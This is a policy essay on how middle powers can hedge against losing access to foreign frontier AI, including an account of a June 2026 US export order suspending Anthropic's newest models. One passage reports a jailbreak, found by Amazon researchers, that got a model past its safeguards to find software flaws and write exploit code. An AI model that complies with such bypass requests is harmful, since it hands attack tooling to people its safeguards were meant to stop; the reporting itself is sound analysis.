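Relying on foreign AI is attractive because it gives a country the strongest available models now, at a small fraction of the cost of building them. It also avoids what Leicht considers the most dangerous mistake, funding a national champion that will never reach the frontier. Officials who have spent several hundred million on one are tempted to wait another year for results, and may force their hospitals and companies to use its inferior products.

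But a contract with a provider doesn't bind the host state. Leicht admits that no agreement can remove the risk of a cut-off, and the deal he considers closest to his model, the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (February 2026) says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. If one of America's closest allies can't get dependable terms, India or Brazil shouldn't expect to. The Stanford memo concludes that much of the world doesn't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, promises matter less than each side's ability to hurt the other.

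Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries make it expensive for AI providers to cut them off. Countries could host the providers' data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, use their products widely and buy their shares. Hosting looks the most promising, because a company that needs land and electricity has a reason to lobby its own government on the customer's behalf. Wide use is riskier, because it increases the customer's losses from a cut-off as well as the company's. The American government may also care less about lost sales than the company does.

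Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for states that choose to align with one superpower. It advises them to get a bilateral agreement that specifies access guarantees, rules for data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. It also advises them to keep enough experts at home that they can test foreign systems and leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. Unlike Leicht's proposal to spread contracts among suppliers, this approach commits a state to one superpower in return for better treatment.

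The United Arab Emirates is Chatham House's main example of a state that gave up the aim of full independence and chose alignment. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI. It offered capital, energy and a useful location, and got advanced models and large investments in return. Few countries could bargain from such a strong position. Alignment may still be the most sensible choice for a state with an urgent military threat and few engineers, because it is quick and relatively simple.

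The exit options are the weak part of this plan. A state has the most bargaining power before it signs, while the provider still wants its land, energy or market. Afterwards its files accumulate in one company's formats and its staff learn that company's tools, so leaving becomes more expensive every year. An exit clause is worth little unless someone has paid to keep switching possible. Chatham House acknowledges that aligning with a superpower is a bet that it will remain willing and able to provide access.

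### Building together

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues argues that because training is a fixed cost, several countries can split the bill for one model and then each use it as much as they like. It also lists talent as a potential advantage, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Members would have guaranteed access, and their differing interests would make it harder for any one of them to withhold the model from the rest. Even if the project fell short of the frontier, it would leave behind trained engineers, data and computing centres.

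The paper rates joint development above importing closed models, adopting open ones or backing national champions. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it judges the existing options by their known faults and the joint project by its design. The paper's count of researchers is also generous, since it includes people born abroad who have worked in the United States for decades and would need a good reason to move.

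The main practical objection is the supply of chips. The paper acknowledges that the project would need American processors, so Washington could delay or stop it. It also says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take far more investment than members have planned. It counts on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. These could train a strong model, but OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, and its supply will have grown by the time the gigafactories open.

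One hope is that members of a group of middle powers could compensate with better research, as DeepSeek did when it came close to the frontier on a smaller budget. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests betting on different methods, particularly in robotics. Leicht doubts that this would work because the leading companies have repeatedly introduced new methods themselves, the search takes a lot of compute, and any successful method would still need large data centres. The group might make an important discovery, but it couldn't count on keeping it secret or being the first to use it at scale.

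In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht included a joint frontier project among the more radical options. It would be run like a private company, with top engineers and as little political interference as possible. Governments would fund it as they fund warplanes, without expecting a profit. He expected Washington to respond with tariffs, limits on intelligence sharing or a ban on chip sales. Such retaliation would especially hurt treaty allies, since they also rely on American intelligence and protection. Leicht admitted that several of his proposals probably won't happen.

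Brookings proposes a more modest approach, modular sovereignty, in which middle powers build shared capacity in some parts of the AI supply chain and continue to import the rest. It recommends concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. American software companies are less entrenched there, and regulators may refuse to let a Chinese-controlled system run critical equipment, however cheap it is.

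The most persuasive part of this plan is its funding method. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction work a year, roughly 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. If European, Japanese and Korean governments committed even a small share of their purchases to one another's suppliers, those companies could borrow against the contracts. Airbus got started with similar advance orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt at shared cloud infrastructure, had committees and technical standards but little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

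Brookings estimates that a credible programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. China is also a strong competitor, having installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If the plan succeeded, it would protect a country from losing control of its railways and hospitals. But for cyber defence, the country would still have to bargain with an American provider, for example to get its central bank the newest model for finding software flaws.

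### Leverage in the supply chain

A country can also try to become indispensable. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC. Chatham House advises other governments to find one or two such niches, concentrate their investment there and block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. As a warning, it cites Google's 2014 purchase of Britain's DeepMind for about $500 million. Energy may offer the best opening for countries without a chip industry, including the Gulf states, Canada and Sweden.

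Leverage can protect a country without a formal promise, because the host has its own reasons to keep the relationship. Chorev expects even the United States and China to continue to need other countries' resources and markets. But most states have nothing comparable to ASML, and building an equivalent could take decades. The American government also has some control over other countries' bottlenecks. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

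Analysts disagree about how openly to use such leverage. Leicht wants middle powers to exploit their bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together. Brookings warns that treating bottlenecks as weapons would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. A Dutch threat to withhold machines could win better access this year but also encourage American companies to fund a competitor, so leverage is most useful when both sides know about it without having to mention it.

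### Four possible futures

The best strategy depends partly on how AI develops. In a piece for the Carnegie Endowment on 28 October 2026, Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil set out four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of open-source or other cheap alternatives.

Fast progress and a large gap lead to "Chokepoint World". One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, protects its research, and prevents distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and China falls further behind. American agencies then have the means and motive to limit who gets the best models. Allied governments may negotiate special access for their agencies, but the public would get much less. Leverage matters most in this scenario because buying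 elsewhere would mean accepting a far weaker system.

The other scenarios are called "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", and their names suggest which combination each describes. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large gap. Customers would still want the best systems but would have more time to negotiate and to build a fallback before it became obsolete. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small gap. Almost everyone could get powerful AI, so the danger would be reorganising companies and public services too slowly. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small gap. A country that trained its workers well could prosper using cheap models, and a cut-off would do little harm.

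The two variables tend to move together. If progress comes mainly from more compute, the country with the most compute will probably advance quickly and pull away from the rest. A joint frontier project would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, but also hardest to complete there. In Adopt for Advantage, it would be easier to build but of little use. The paper considers supply-chain leverage a safer option because it should help in almost every future. It also recommends keeping options open and gathering information, but warns against waiting for certainty. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors paid off because Taiwan made it long before anyone could be sure of the result.

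The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour one scenario. Open-weight models lag the frontier by a few months, which matters little for ordinary work but a lot for cyber defence. The same country may therefore fit the Adopt for Advantage scenario when it buys software for schools and the Chokepoint World scenario when it protects its banks.

### When a fallback is worth paying for

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when hedging is worth its cost. Suppose that access to foreign frontier AI is worth 10 a year to a country. In a year when the host cuts it off, the country gets nothing and loses a further 5, because its offices and hospitals have come to rely on the service. A home-built system would bring in 4 a year after costs, whatever the host did. The country could also import and maintain a fallback, which costs 1 every year and turns the outcome of a cut-off year from −5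 into +3 before that cost. Let *p* be the probability of a cut-off in any one year. The expected yearly values are:

- Dependence: 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*
- Hedging: 9(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 9 − 7*p*
- Home-built system: 4

| Chance of a cut-off in a year | Dependence | Hedging | Home-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 9.25 | 8.65 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 8.13 | 8.13 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4 |
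| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.65 | 4.03 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | 2.7 | 4 |

Hedging is better than dependence when 9 − 7*p* is greater than 10 − 15*p*, which is true once *p* exceeds 0.125, or one cut-off year in eight. It remains the best choice until *p* reaches 5/7, about 0.71, when the home-built system becomes better. Without a fallback, the country would stop importing at *p* = 0.4. An American provider may therefore keep a nervous customer for longer if the customer has a fallback.

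The cheaper the fallback, the wider the range of cut-off risks over which hedging is the best choice. If the fallback costs *c* a year, hedging is best when the yearly chance of a cut-off is between *c*/8 and (6 − *c*)/7. A country that can keep an open-weight model ready for 0.2 a year should do so even if it expects a cut-off only once in forty years. At a cost of 3, hedging is best only between about 0.38 and 0.43, and above 3.2 it is never best. This is a good argument for a modest fallback that keeps essential services running, and against an expensive national model meant to match everything the foreign one does.

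The strategies change different numbers in this calculation. Negotiated terms and supply-chain leverage are meant to reduce *p*. Software that works with several models reduces the loss from a cut-off, and pooled development is meant to raise the value of a home-built system above 4. The gap Carnegie describes between the best and cheapest systems affects the value of access, set here at 10. If access were worth 20 and nothing else changed, hedging would still overtake dependence at a *p* of 0.125, because both provide the same access in normal years. However, hedging would beat the home-built system until *p* reached about 0.88.

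Nobody knows the value of *p*. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed that a cut-off can happen, but one episode is little evidence of how often to expect another. Losing access for only one month every year would be roughly equivalent to a *p* of 0.083, which is too low to justify the fallback on the original numbers. But a cut-off is most likely during a political crisis, when losing the service could do much more damage. If the loss were 15 instead of 5, a fallback would be worthwhile once *p* reached about 0.056.

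The calculation also assumes that hedging doesn't affect the host's behaviour. At *p* = 0.2, hedging is worth 7.6 and dependence 7. If the host resented the fallback and this raised the risk to 0.3, hedging would be worth only 6.9, less than the 7 the country would have had by staying wholly dependent. This is a concern for governments that deal with both Washington and Beijing.

### Hedging between two blocs

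In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, it gives more weight to what countries can contribute when choosing members than earlier American schemes did. Japan and South Korea manufacture chips, Australia has minerals, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

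China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and its founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Beijing presents it as open to everyone and as a place where developing countries can help write the rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Daily Sabah that China has to court other countries because it is building a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies.

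Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed up to Pax Silica in late June 2026, and three weeks after visiting Washington, its AI minister went to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, which both sides want. Its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, while local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. For a country between Russia and China, refusing either offer would have had drawbacks. Even so, Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, described Kazakhstan's position as very precarious.

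Washington has tried to discourage this. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes another line from the State Department's draft letter to 35 governments that says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". By October the department was saying much the same publicly, telling Daily Sabah's reporters that a country could not be a trusted Pax Silica partner while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" allows officials to tolerate a member that signs China's documents but does little else.

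On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Kazakhstan's absence doesn't show that Washington punished it, since the EU is also missing. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups on proposed subjects including AI adoption, supply chains and security. Judging by their titles, none is specifically about guaranteed access. The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the agreement by whether it changes how members get chips, minerals and energy.

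Other countries hedge more quietly, through what they buy. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain launched a platform on a Chinese open model in September 2026, and the kingdom also has a deal for Nvidia chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration and is hosting a new Anthropic office, but has said it is considering WAICO membership. Mari Pangestu, a senior Indonesian economic official, said her country wanted to belong to both groups and choose the best system. None of the three has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so each can deal with China without putting an alliance at risk.

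Treaty allies have less freedom. A Japanese academic told Daily Sabah that Japan would stay close to the United States on security and advanced chips but would not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses. Using Chinese models would save money and give Japanese companies experience with an alternative, but it would do little for the armed forces, which could hardly rely on them in a dispute with China. The most useful hedges for Japan's defence ministry are domestic models and joint projects with other allies, but these cost more.

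Poorer countries with little to sell may have only one offer. AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, has found Chinese state grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the main recipients. For a government not on an American access list, Chinese help is often the only way to get started, so calling it a hedge overstates how much choice the government has.

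### Public trust in the United States and China

Public opinion could make it easier or harder for governments to lean toward the United States or China. According to Daily Sabah, recent Pew Research Center surveys found that people in middle-income countries are becoming more positive about China's role in AI and more willing to trust it to regulate the technology. This trend doesn't mean that they trust China more than the United States, and it is little evidence of opinion in richer allies such as Germany and Japan.

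Trusting a country to regulate AI differs from trusting it to keep a service running. Someone could approve of Chinese regulation and still not want a Chinese company to store their medical records. Officials also tend to worry about things a general survey doesn't measure, such as whether a supplier could withdraw a model during a dispute. Participants at the Stanford workshop reported that foreign reactions to the June 2026 restrictions had focused much more on America's ability to switch models off than on the dangers the US government cited to justify them.

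If the trend Pew found continues, it will matter most in countries like Indonesia, where the government already wants to work with both the United States and China and would face less opposition at home to using Chinese models. In Japan or South Korea, public attitudes to China would have to change enormously before they outweighed the alliance with the United States. If people in those countries lost trust in Washington, they would be more likely to support domestic AI than a Chinese supplier.

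## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by shutting them down for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the restrictions as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

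### Project Glasswing

By June, Anthropic had been restricting access to its strongest model for two months. On 7 April it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through a programme of the same name, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it to repair important software. The eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

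The announcement gave the US government no say in who received the model, though Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with officials. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies to the original 50 or so. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, was already using Mythos, so the government, as a customer, had an interest in how Anthropic divided its capacity. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations.

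Those talks evidently went well, because on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, twice as many as the White House had objected to. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were based in more than 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic selected organisations rather than countries, and estimated that a major attack on the software of most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A small country's national electricity company would struggle to meet that test, however much its government wanted it included.

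### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

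Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before making either model available in any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

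CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans at home. The company did so because it couldn't separate them from everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider normally sees an account, a means of payment and an internet address, none of which reveals citizenship. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, but not to their American colleagues. Business customers' users were even harder to check, because the customers' own software sends requests to the model on behalf of a whole workforce. Anthropic could have asked for passports, as banks do, but it says Fable 5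 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's older models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model until that week. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their software could therefore switch to an older model, with some rewriting and checking.

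The legal basis was disputed. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. Others said the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses a closed model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagrees and thinks such letters can restrict remote use from abroad.

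On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process required by law for listing an emerging technology, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Anthropic complied with the controls without waiting for answers. Commerce then lifted the controls by letter, as it had imposed them, which left the legal question open for future cases.

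### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but it gave no evidence for this. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

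Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. It said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure.

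Anthropic's later tests supported its position on the jailbreak. The company reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak offered Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because it was testing its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

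This reply doesn't deal with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to break, so its safety depended mainly on who had it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the United States had expressed concern that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. That is a more serious worry than the jailbreak, and comparing Fable 5 with other models doesn't answer it. But it would have justified removing only one partner rather than cutting off every foreigner.

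The order may also have had political motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. A foreign customer could suspect that it had lost service because of a dispute it had no part in. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes the dispute less likely to be the whole explanation.

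### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 government-approved companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and was prepared to release it in stages. It had not expected the government to vet each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo quoted by The Decoder that approval would be "customer by customer".

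OpenAI acted on a request, without an export order. According to Fortune (2026), the company described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme, under which developers could show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release. Lawyers at Spencer Fane think the action against Anthropic made this scheme coercive in practice. That seems right, since every company would have known what had happened to its competitor that month.

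An informal request is in some ways harder for other states to deal with than an order. An export control is a legal act, so a foreign ministry can protest against it and a court may be able to review it. When a company agrees to a request, a customer left off the list can complain only to the company. OpenAI publicly objected that the process kept its best tools from "global partners", among others, and said it should not become the long-term default. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. The delay was over by early July, DW reported.

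### How the controls ended

Commerce relaxed its order against Anthropic in two steps:

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for use abroad or by any foreign person | Licence needed for use abroad or by any foreign person | Keep the rule until further notice |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's | No change | Change the list at any time and adjust the licence rules |
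| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Reimpose a licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The list of 26 June contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies. From then on, a German engineer at an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5, but the German central bank, which had asked for European access in the spring, could not. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the model that mattered most to foreign security agencies, limited to the American organisations approved on 26 June even after the export controls ended. It said it was still working with the government on access for other American and foreign partners.

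In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also offered designated US agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant share of compute for government research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests. This change affects every user worldwide, although only the US government asked for it.

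The letter of 30 June doesn't specify what would count as a change of circumstances. Spencer Fane's lawyers found that it gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and gave customers nothing. The strategic restraint that Ikenberry recommends to leading states would have called for at least some of these rights. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). For foreign governments, this was probably the most important statement of the episode, because it treats a model's release abroad as something the commerce secretary approves.

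### What other governments said and did

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode again showed why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

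The Commission's wording didn't quite fit the first two weeks, when Americans had also lost access to the models. It fits the 26 June list much better, because Commerce then restored access based on each organisation's country.

G7 leaders met in France the following week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due at a working dinner with them on 17 June, while his staff were still negotiating with the Commerce Department in Washington. According to The State of AI, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had cited the shutdown before the summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology.

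Britain had more reason than most countries to feel let down, because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order still applied to British users. Saran (2026), in the trade press article *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on allies and needed to fix its start-up funding and build more of its own technology.

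Spending commitments are better evidence than statements, but they count as a response to the June order only if they can be linked to it. The largest European candidate, the gigafactory scheme, doesn't count because the Commission announced it long before the order. At most, the June events made the spending easier to defend.

Some governments later made commitments that brought them closer to the United States. Britain, Japan and India all signed Pax Silica's San Francisco declaration in November, five months after the cut-off, despite India's alarm over Mythos in the spring and Japan's investment in its own models. The declaration doesn't settle the terms on which they get American models, so signing it is weak evidence that they were content with those terms, but it does show that they still thought membership worth having.

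Singapore, another signatory, also has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the safe adoption of AI. Such a memorandum can bring training, advice and a familiar contact at the company, but it does not bind the Commerce Department.

Private companies had more direct remedies, at least in theory. Spencer Fane's lawyers advised customers to add contract terms for government-ordered shutdowns, covering who pays, how quickly the supplier must provide a substitute and when the customer may leave. They also suggested requiring suppliers to disclose any pending export action. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers told companies to find every place where their software called the two models and to keep records of what they had used instead. Such contract terms would also be useful to a European bank or hospital, but they would only settle who bears the loss, not keep the service running.

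### Building models or securing access

European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. The Science Media Center, which gathers expert comments for journalists, published several of theirs. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that Europe must develop and run its own capable models because American ones can be shut off at any time without explanation. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She warned that anyone who waited for the structures to exist would have little influence over them.

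Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wanted Europe to secure access to US models by contract, tie the contracts to data centre investments and back them with credible trade threats. He thought more investment in European AI was the wrong answer, because Europe wouldn't be able to develop models like Mythos or Fable 5 in competition with the United States.

Two others made building seem more difficult, though neither rejected it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said that Europe needed several providers of its own, because companies may stop publishing open-weight models whenever it suits them. That is a weakness in any plan to rely on downloads, since a copy on a European computer would remain available but become outdated. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large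 data centres and the power plants to run them. He noted that electricity generation in Germany had dropped to its 1985 level.

Röttger is probably right about the next few years, since nothing Europe started in June 2026 could have replaced Mythos 5 by December. But the June order showed a weakness in his plan, because Anthropic's existing contracts didn't keep the models running for even one evening after the letter arrived. A contract with a provider would protect Europe only if the American government had also agreed to it, or feared the consequences of overriding it. The plan therefore needs his trade threats, which would have to come from governments willing to risk a wider dispute with the United States, a country that Europe depends on for much of its defence.

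Much of the disagreement is about which services Europe needs to keep running. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defined digital sovereignty as being able to use critical technology even during geopolitical conflicts, and said that this doesn't require self-sufficiency. A tax office could meet his standard with an older open-weight model on European servers, so its needs don't justify building a European frontier model or making a trade threat. A cyber defence agency needs access to frontier models now and would also benefit from having a European supplier in ten years.

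Geiping also questions Anthropic's frequent comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, which CIA director John Ratcliffe repeated on the day the controls ended. An ally can leave nuclear weapons to its protector because its factories don't run on them. But companies use AI in their daily work, so a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could damage the economy as well as defence. This risk grows as Europe adopts more American AI.

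### How much the episode proves

The June cut-off did little harm to most foreign users. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Access returned in less than three weeks, and in the meantime they could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model. By the earlier calculation, losing all foreign frontier AI for 18 days every year would not justify paying for a fallback. A finance ministry that did nothing after June was therefore behaving sensibly, but its inaction doesn't show what it would do if every American model were unavailable for a year.

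Cyber defenders had stronger grounds for complaint. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Flaws that Mythos 5 could have found in June remained in July, which gave attackers those weeks to look for them.

The protests did not visibly lead customers to leave within six months, but that is too soon to expect it. Large customers sign contracts for years, and a government looking for a frontier model from another friendly country may not find one. Britain and Japan may have signed in San Francisco because they were satisfied or because they had no better alternative. Governments' decisions when their current contracts end will be better evidence, especially for uses where an older model would do.

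Usage figures don't yet show whether the cut-off changed which models foreign users choose. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter was already rising steeply before the order, so any further rise after June would partly continue that trend. The Saudi company Humain chose a Chinese open model in September, but a cheap open model would have appealed to it without any cut-off. A fall in foreign use of Claude relative to both American use of Claude and foreign use of its American competitors would be persuasive evidence, but only the providers have those figures.

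The episode gives anyone who had assumed that the chance of a cut-off was close to zero reason to raise that estimate. Before June, a government could treat a cut-off as a remote possibility that American commercial interests would prevent. It now knows that the Commerce Department can stop a service in an evening and that a company worth over $900 billion will comply. The two best-known American developers were also restricted in the same month, which makes it harder to dismiss the first order as a personal feud.

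Foreign users may also have less American support if they are cut off again. In June, Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign, so American companies lost the models too, and American executives and members of Congress had their own reasons to complain. The members' letter mentioned the effect on use inside the United States. Companies are now getting better at identifying their users. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers advised businesses to determine which foreign nationals could reach the models through their systems. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models. Its announcement mentions no nationality test, but Anthropic could easily add one because it already vets each applicant. A later order could then cut off only foreigners, which would give far fewer Americans a reason to object.

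## What has made allies stop relying on a dominant supplier before?

It will take years to learn whether the June cut-off changes which AI systems other governments buy, but satellite launches, satellite navigation, international payments and office software have longer records. In each case, European governments or institutions depended on something the United States controlled, disliked the terms and tried to replace it. These cases are a biased sample, because historians paid less attention to allies that stayed with an American supplier. For example, Britain cancelled its own satellite rocket, Black Arrow, in 1971, partly because American launches were cheaper.

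### Satellite launches

In the 1960s, a Western European country that wanted to put a communications satellite in orbit needed an American rocket. The US government was committed to Intelsat, an American-led organisation that ran a single global satellite network, and didn't want to launch satellites that would compete with that network. The government issued its first directive restricting such help in September 1965.

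American officials knew the policy was hard to defend. In a memo released by the US National Archives, one warned that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite independent of Intelsat, it could not refuse to launch a European one. Allowing national systems but not regional ones would look like discrimination in favour of Canadians and Americans.

By February 1971, the Europeans were considering giving up their troubled rocket programme to join the American space programme planned to follow Apollo. In the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, William Rogers wrote that they would do so only if the United States promised to launch their regional telecommunications satellites. He called this the most difficult political issue in the talks, because such a promise could hurt Intelsat. According to a history published by ESA, the European Space Agency, there had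 also been an American proposal for an international arrangement to assure launches, so that other countries would not depend solely on Washington.

Washington's eventual offer was more limited. According to the text published by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, the United States promised to launch peaceful satellites whether or not Europe joined the American programme. But satellites for international public telecommunications, the ones the Europeans most expected Washington to refuse to launch, had to meet extra conditions tied to Intelsat.

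France and West Germany were building two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and had hoped to launch them on a European rocket. When that rocket failed, they turned to NASA, which launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the plan to compete with Intelsat.

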